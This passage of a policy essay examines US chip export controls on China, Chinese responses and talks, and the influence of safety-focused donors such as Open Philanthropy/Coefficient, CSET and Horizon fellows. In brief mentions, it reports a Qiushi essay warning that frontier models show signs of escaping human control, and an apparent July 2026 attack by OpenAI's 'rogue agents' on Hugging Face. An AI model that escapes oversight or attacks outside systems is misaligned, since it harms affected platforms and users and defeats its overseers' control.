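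| 29 September 2025: Entity List restrictions extended to majority-owned companies | On 9 October, controls on rare earths, including some goods made abroad |
| 16 November 2026: licences for remote access | The next day, protests and a threat of countermeasures |

The strongest response in the table, the rare-earth controls of October 2025, followed a September ownership rule that was not specifically about AI chips. By Cui's account, that rule raised the number of restricted Chinese companies from just over 1,100 to many thousands. It would therefore be wrong to attribute the whole mineral dispute to the chip controls, although 13 of the 23 companies that Washington had listed earlier in September were chip companies.

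Cui calls the October measures reciprocal. China copied the American ownership rule within ten days. It also claimed authority over some foreign goods made with Chinese technology, as the United States does for American technology under its foreign direct product rule. Both governments later suspended their new measures in a trade truce, which now runs until 10 January 2027 (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). American controls have given China a legal model for its own controls, which it can use to restrict supplies that American industry needs.

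China's retaliation has mostly stayed within trade. In July 2026 the Chinese embassy condemned a plan to add three chip bills to the defence bill and told Washington to stop "weaponising" trade and technology, as Chow reported. Two months later, China agreed to the AI dialogue.

The November rule on remote access is an even closer test because it took effect on the day the presidents met in Shenzhen. Two days earlier, China's Foreign Ministry had called the rule "typical economic coercion" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The Commerce Ministry said the rule departed from what the two leaders had agreed and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). The summit still went ahead and produced the statement on military AI.

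These cases are good evidence that new controls do not stop all cooperation on AI, but much weaker evidence about an agreement to limit AI development. An incident channel is useful to governments that distrust each other, perhaps more than to those that don't, and neither side gives up any capability by opening one. A limit on training would require both sides to give up capability and would depend far more on trust.

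Chips may also have become less valuable as something to offer China. Cui thinks Beijing had hoped for looser controls, but between July and August 2025 it began to care more about the security of American chips and about protecting its own chipmakers from competition.

That August, US Representative John Moolenaar proposed letting China buy only chips slightly better than the best it could make, while keeping its total computing power below 10 percent of America's. A Chinese official who read this could reasonably conclude that even permission to buy chips was part of a plan to keep China behind.

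Beijing has refused to admit hundreds of thousands of H200s waiting in Hong Kong, which suggests that promising more of them would gain Washington little. China might value Blackwell chips, rented computing power or chipmaking equipment more, but the AI Overwatch Act would prevent the president from offering Blackwell-class chips until at least mid-2028. Chatham House calls Washington's policy "inconsistent and mercurial", and after the reversals over the H20, Beijing has reason to doubt that any concession would last.

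### Chinese concern about losing control

China would be more likely to accept real limits if its leaders thought AI could escape human control. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on global AI governance warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay also warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

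The essay does not commit the government to anything, and it serves Beijing's interests, since fear of losing control of AI is a good argument for global rules that would bind the United States. But Beijing could have called for such rules without telling party members that AI might threaten human survival. The essay is therefore some evidence against the view that Chinese officials consider the danger an American invention.

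Chinese technology media had been reporting such ideas for some time. AI Frontiers studied Chinese coverage of four Western essays and estimates that Amodei's essay and *AI 2027*, a scenario of an American-Chinese race to superintelligence, each probably reached more than a million readers. More than 20 articles covered each of them, but only six covered *Superintelligence Strategy*, which is about how the two countries might deter each other.

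State media paid much less attention. One state outlet picked up two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third. The study concludes that the government has not settled on an official line about transformative AI. This leaves room for foreign ideas. Sheehan's research describes how Chinese academics and journalists pass on international debates to the people who write regulations.

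The chip controls have not stopped arguments about losing control of AI from spreading, but someone who finds those arguments convincing may still think China must catch up before it agrees to any limit.

### No China without controls

All these talks took place under the controls, so nobody can observe how China would have behaved since 2022 without the controls. Critics can point out that the AI dialogue followed Trump's decision to allow H200 sales. Supporters can answer that the United States was still well ahead, and that Bessent said China was talking because of that lead. The dialogue also followed the release of models that could carry out cyberattacks, which might have brought the two governments together regardless of the chip rules.

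Other disputes make it hard to isolate the effect of the chip controls. In October 2026 Washington ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and China's Commerce Ministry protested in much the same terms it uses about the chip controls (China Economic Net's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026). Tariffs have also disrupted relations several times since 2025. Even without the controls, the two countries would have had plenty of reasons to distrust each other.

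The closest available comparison is between China's behavior at two talks held soon after new US controls, and the results conflict. In Geneva in 2024, China reportedly refused to discuss safety because of the controls, but in Shenzhen in 2026 it agreed to a principle on military AI three days after Washington announced new controls. However, the American president had changed between the two talks, and a general principle on military decisions is easier to accept than limits on AI development.

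More evidence may come soon. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December, the trade truce ends on 10 January, and data centres that serve large Chinese customers need licences by 17 February. The critics will have a much stronger case if Beijing suspends the AI dialogue and blames the chip rules. If it instead offers inspections in return for chips, supporters will have their first direct evidence that the controls can win safety concessions.

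## Whether philanthropists should shape this policy

Safety-focused donors have paid for research, training and advocacy on export controls, which might reduce or increase the risk of catastrophe. Critics object that private money should not have such a role in foreign policy. The objection matters more if the donors had real influence, which people have disputed since soon after the first controls of October 2022.

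### Who was behind the 2022 rules

*Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), published in the American socialist magazine Jacobin, called longtermists "key players" in Biden's decision on export controls. Longtermists think that protecting the far future is among the most important moral tasks today, and many of them work on AI risk for that reason. According to the article, they promoted the controls through a government commission and through CSET, the think tank that Open Philanthropy helped found. The article says they then argued for the controls before Congress, and that some took White House posts where they could put the idea into practice. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) went further, saying that CSET seemed to have "carefully directed" the rules.

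The original documents support only part of this. Jacobin dates the commission's report to 2019, but the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence published its final report, with the recommendations on exports, in March 2021. The report urged the United States, Japan and the Netherlands to adopt a policy of "presumptive denial" for chipmaking equipment, according to The Financial Express's *US panel recommends export 'choke points' to prevent Chinese dominance in semiconductors*. For high-end chips, it proposed narrower controls on uses that violate human rights, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Final Recommendations from the National Security Commission on AI*. Longtermists did not control the commission. Congress and the executive branch nominated its 15 members, who agreed on the final report by consensus, according to the commission itself. Jason Matheny,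 CSET's founding director, was one of the 15.

Jacobin also cites testimony by Matheny and by Saif Khan, a CSET researcher. In *Machines, Artificial Intelligence, & the Workforce*, Matheny (2020) spoke mostly about immigration, research funding and testing AI systems. He mentioned export controls in one clause, and only for the equipment used to make advanced chips. Jacobin quotes Khan as wanting controls "to ensure that democracies lead in advanced chips". The full sentence, in *Advancing Effective U.S. Policy for Strategic Competition with China* (Khan, 2021), is also about chipmaking equipment. Khan wanted tight limits on technology exports to human rights abusers, but he did not ask Congress to stop sales of AI chips to China. He also recommended working with China to "avoid races to the bottom".

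CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, which Khan cited for his recommendation, proposed keeping China dependent on the United States and its allies for imports of advanced chips, including those used for AI. That requires someone to sell China the chips, so the proposal was closer to Ben Thompson's position, which is to restrict chipmaking machines and sell the chips, than to the rules of October 2022. It also shared an aim with Jensen Huang, who wants Chinese developers to keep relying on American technology.

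Jacobin's point about White House posts is much stronger. The Wire China's *Jason Matheny on Tech National Security and China* (2024) reports that Matheny held three at once, including coordinator for technology at the National Security Council. Drawing on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that Khan, Ben Buchanan and Tarun Chhabra also moved from CSET into the Biden administration. Chris McGuire came from the commission's staff. Before Biden took office, the group already had instructions to start work on controls for chipmaking equipment, and they later extended the plan to AI chips. Several former officials described Chhabra as a key architect of the policy. Gregory Allen, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were the two most influential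 institutions outside government on the subject.

Some other people Jacobin names fit its argument less well. Kevin Wolf, a senior export-control official under Obama, joined CSET in February 2022. Biden had approved the controls by early 2022, so Wolf's work at CSET can hardly have inspired them. Eric Schmidt, the former Google chairman who led the commission, has warned about AI risk, but critics of the article replied that he has never put the long-term future first. They thought he saw AI much as an earlier generation saw the atomic bomb, as a dangerous technology that America should build before its rivals.

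National security officials had their own reasons for the controls. Trump's first administration put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, extended the foreign direct product rule to it in 2020 and pressed the Netherlands to restrict sales by ASML. Export Compliance Daily's *House Committee Considering New Semiconductor Export Controls* (2020) shows that a House committee was considering further chip controls before Biden's election. According to The Wire China, Biden told his staff to keep the controls narrow but to "go for the jugular" in technological competition with China more broadly. His officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy the H100. They saw more reason to hurry in August 2022, when China fired missiles near Taiwan after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited the island.

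Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI plan, thinks the controls were always about economic competition and doubts that military concerns were ever the real motive. His explanation is no closer to Jacobin's than the military one is.

Defenders of CSET add that it often corrected exaggerated claims about Chinese AI. *Dewey Murdick's Testimony Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* said that the United States still had "a large lead" in AI chips, algorithms and other core technologies. This is some evidence that CSET was not spreading alarm, although a senator might also conclude that a large lead was worth protecting.

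The record shows that people from CSET, a donor-funded think tank, had access to the White House and that their ideas shaped the plan, but not that CSET directed its former staff or that the rules would not exist without it. Some controls on equipment seem likely in any case, because Trump's officials had already begun to impose them. It is harder to judge whether the restrictions on AI chips would have happened without CSET. The president of SemiAnalysis called them one of the biggest surprises in the rules, and they came from a small group of officials that included several CSET alumni. Different officials might have chosen a weaker rule, or waited until Chinese companies had stocked up on H100s. The donors' most important contribution may therefore have been to support the CSET alumni earlier in their careers.

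The evidence about the October 2023 revision is more direct. Matheny, by then head of RAND, told an internal meeting that month that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. "Informed" is vague, and heads of research organisations have reason to claim influence. But if funders count the controls among the successes of people they support, as Luke Muehlhauser tentatively did, they also have to accept some responsibility for any harm.

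### Acting without voters

In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Cari Tuna describes the lack of constraints on donors as an advantage. Governments have to justify their decisions to voters and businesses answer to shareholders, she says, while philanthropists are freer to take risks. She cites the research behind the contraceptive pill and the Green Revolution as speculative bets that succeeded.

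This argument is stronger for funding science than for influencing foreign policy. A donor who funds failed vaccine research has mostly lost money, but donors who help bring about a policy that starts an arms race would put people everywhere at risk, including those in China and other countries who cannot vote in American elections.

In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) put similar questions to Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive. Berger said philanthropy is suited to causes with a strong ethical argument but no majority of voters or paying customers behind them. On AI, he said that governments move slowly and that companies should not regulate themselves. Redwood Research, which Berger says would not exist without philanthropy, is a good example. OpenAI brought it in to help analyse the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents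 on Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers.

Chip controls fit his description less well. Members of both parties in Congress support them, and so do some companies that gain from them. Berger also said Coefficient doesn't spend more on American democracy because other donors already support it. By the same standard, the case for paying people to promote chip controls is weaker than it was in 2019, when far fewer people worked on the subject.

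Donors can answer that they didn't decide the policy, since Biden approved the controls, BIS wrote them, and Trump was free to withdraw them. But Buchanan argues in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that technical understanding shapes chip policy more than passion or lobbying does. If he is right, a donor who pays for technical expertise can have a lot of influence without asking for a particular rule.

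### Donor-supported staff in government

Buchanan's own appointment is one of the disputed cases. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), which draws on records obtained under the Freedom of Information Act, reports that Matheny hired him under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. This law lets federal agencies borrow experts from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown University kept paying his salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed it monthly.

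Taxpayers, not Open Philanthropy, paid for Buchanan's work in the White House. His possible conflict of interest comes from CSET, where he worked before and could expect to return. Between 2019 and 2021, CSET received $97 million from Open Philanthropy and had almost no other funder. In 2024 the Republican senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies that experts hired this way might shape policy to benefit their organisations' funders, and he named Moskovitz. Buchanan told the Examiner that he followed all the ethics rules and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

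The Examiner also says that Trump rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports". He rescinded the Diffusion Rule, but the China controls that Buchanan worked on remained in force.

The question applies more directly to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, because it can pay its fellows while they work in government. The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, plus others at the White House and the Defense and Commerce departments. Open Philanthropy provided Horizon's first $2.9 million, and Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023. Horizon says one fellow did work "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another studied the controls at BIS. Both received offers to stay in government.

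Jim Banks also hosted a Horizon fellow before he introduced the GAIN AI Act. His office did not tell the Examiner whether the fellow had worked on the bill. The timing does not show that the fellow influenced it, since Banks had his own reasons to be tough on China. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, thinks it is improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funders have an interest. Horizon says it takes no policy positions, does not select fellows for their opinions and lets the host office direct all their work. A person close to Horizon said some fellows are sceptical of export controls.

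Horizon's reply deals with instructions, but a donor can influence policy without giving any. Congress has few technical staff, so a programme that trains people interested in AI risk changes who is available to advise congressional offices. The offices benefit from the help and can ignore the advice. They would get a wider range of views if several funders with different interests paid for such fellowships, or if Congress hired more experts itself.

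### Stakes in AI companies

Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. Matheny and Buchanan joined the government around the same time. Anthropic gains if chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, so critics suspect that the donors' interest in controls was partly financial.

The dates suggest that this conflict of interest does not explain how the policy began. Open Philanthropy had funded CSET since 2019, and Matheny recommended controls on chipmaking equipment in September 2020, several months before the funding round. The conflict became more serious later, as the stake grew to a reported $500 million. At that value, a 0.05 percent rise would have been worth more than Open Philanthropy's grant for research on enforcing the chip controls. Nobody has shown that the stake affected any grant, but outsiders cannot rule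 it out. ChinaTalk notes that Chhabra now heads national security policy at Anthropic, which adds to the suspicion.

In 2025 Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic stake to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He could no longer profit personally, but the charity would still have more to give away if Anthropic's value rose. Coefficient adopted a stricter policy in October 2026. By default, it and Good Ventures will keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in, and will donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Manifund reports that Coefficient wants its AI policy funding to be independent of any financial interest in the companies affected. The policy deals well with the conflict of interest in new investments, but it isn't clear that it covers the Anthropic stake, which dates from 2021.

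It also does not cover the investments of Coefficient's other donors. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI could create $370 billion in charitable assets. If the owners gave away a tenth each year, they would give $37 billion, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to receive much of the new money. Berger says "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and that Coefficient does not have the same personal stake in disputes between the companies. That may be true of its staff, but a donor who still owns Anthropic shares gains from a rule that weakens Chinese laboratories, whichever organisation passes on the donation.

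TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* raises a related problem. If AI companies' shareholders fund the work of examining those companies, a fall in share prices would reduce the funding, perhaps just when the companies had more reason to cut corners.

Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, which avoids most of this conflict of interest but leaves it with fewer possible donors. Coefficient could adopt the same rule for chip policy alone and spend AI employees' donations on subjects where the donors' shares create no conflict, such as malaria.

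### "Doomers" and lobbyists

In autumn 2025 Nvidia attacked the GAIN AI Act as the product of left-wing paranoia spread by "AI doomers", a mocking name for people who think AI may destroy humanity. David Sacks used the same label. The campaign surprised Republicans who supported the act, which Banks called an "America First amendment".

The label was mostly wrong about the act's supporters. Many members of Congress want stricter controls for reasons that have little to do with AI escaping human control. The House Select Committee on the CCP, for example, cites China's plans for AI-enabled warfare and "global digital authoritarianism". But safety donors had funded some of the think tanks on the supporters' side, and Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow, so Nvidia could shift the debate from chips to funding. Moskovitz is also an easy target for Republicans because he announced a $20 million donation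 in 2016 to help defeat Trump.

It is unclear how much the campaign contributed to the act's defeat, since Nvidia also lobbied against the act by conventional means. Despite the label, three other chip measures made it into the next year's defence bill. The damage to other safety work could last longer if Republican officials come to see proposals for testing AI models as part of the same cause.

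Defenders of the donors answer that chip companies also spend heavily to influence policy, such as the $5 million that Banks said Nvidia spent to fight him. The three largest American makers of chipmaking equipment also hired a Washington lobbying firm after the 2022 rules. A person familiar with their discussions told The Wire China that the companies persuaded many officials to keep the restrictions narrow, which let them keep doing a great deal of business in China. WTTL's *McCaul Security Trumps Chips Profits* describes industry officials going to Capitol Hill to argue against further controls, with a statement from their trade association.

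CSET's $97 million over three years comes to about $32 million a year, more than six times what Banks said Nvidia spent, so these figures do not show that the companies outspent the donors. The comparison is loose, because CSET studied many subjects and published its findings, while Nvidia's lobbyists were trying to defeat a particular bill.

Nvidia could easily spend far more. In a single quarter of 2026, it returned to shareholders about 28 times what Coefficient expects to spend on AI safety in the whole year. Huang also has direct access to Trump, which money does not reliably buy. Nvidia's lobbyists failed to stop the controls under Biden, but in 2025 Huang appealed to Trump himself and got the H20 ban reversed.

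Even if the companies did spend more, that would not settle whether donors should be involved, but it would strengthen the case for disclosure by everyone. When Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation published a report on chip smuggling in March 2025, Nvidia contacted him within an hour to ask for a meeting. A congressional aide who hears from both should know that Hammond's think tank has received money from Jaan Tallinn and that Nvidia wants to sell more chips.

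Safety donors already publish most of their grants, which made it much easier for journalists to trace the money. Longview's private funds are an exception, and the Examiner needed a records request to learn the terms of Buchanan's appointment.

### What an unsure donor can do

A donor who does not know whether the controls reduce the risk of catastrophe can pay for research that might settle the question. Useful subjects would include how Beijing would respond to an offer to ease the controls and how much a shortage of chips delays Chinese laboratories. However, Congress may vote on the defence bill long before a new study is finished. Research is also of little use if no result would change the donor's mind.

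Suppose a donor has $10 million and thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the controls help. Each million spent on enforcing them does 10 units of good if they help and 10 units of harm if they don't. Spending all $10 million on enforcement would do 20 units of good on average. A $2 million study that was certain to give the right answer would raise the average to 48, because the donor would spend the remaining $8 million only if the controls helped. If the study were right 70 percent of the time, the average would be 24 units, and at 65 percent it would be 20, the same as without the study. Research on how foreign governments will behave may well be right less than 65 percent of the time.

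A donor who funds only researchers who already favour export controls will mostly get arguments for controls, however careful the work is. The donor could counter this by paying researchers on both sides to agree beforehand on what evidence would count against each position.

Funders could also support both enforcement and dialogue with China, as SFF has done, and accept that enforcement may undermine the dialogue. Giving through separate organisations would make the connection less visible to Chinese scientists, but it would also make the funding less open, and private influence is easier to defend when it is open.

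The third option is to stay out of the debate. Chip companies, cloud companies, AI developers and China hawks would still lobby, and fewer of the people involved would care mainly about AI catastrophe. Tuna regrets that Coefficient was slow to fund work on lead poisoning while it waited for more data, and she says uncertainty "doesn't have to mean inaction". But everyone knew that less lead exposure was better, whereas a donor who acts quickly on chip controls might make things worse.

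If philanthropists stay out, enforcement will probably suffer less than dialogue. The US government already has strong reasons to catch smugglers, while few other funders would pay for private talks between American and Chinese scientists. Staying out is also harder than it sounds, because general support for RAND or CSET helps pay for their work on chips. A donor who wants no part in the policy has to restrict each grant to other subjects, which makes the money less useful to the recipient.
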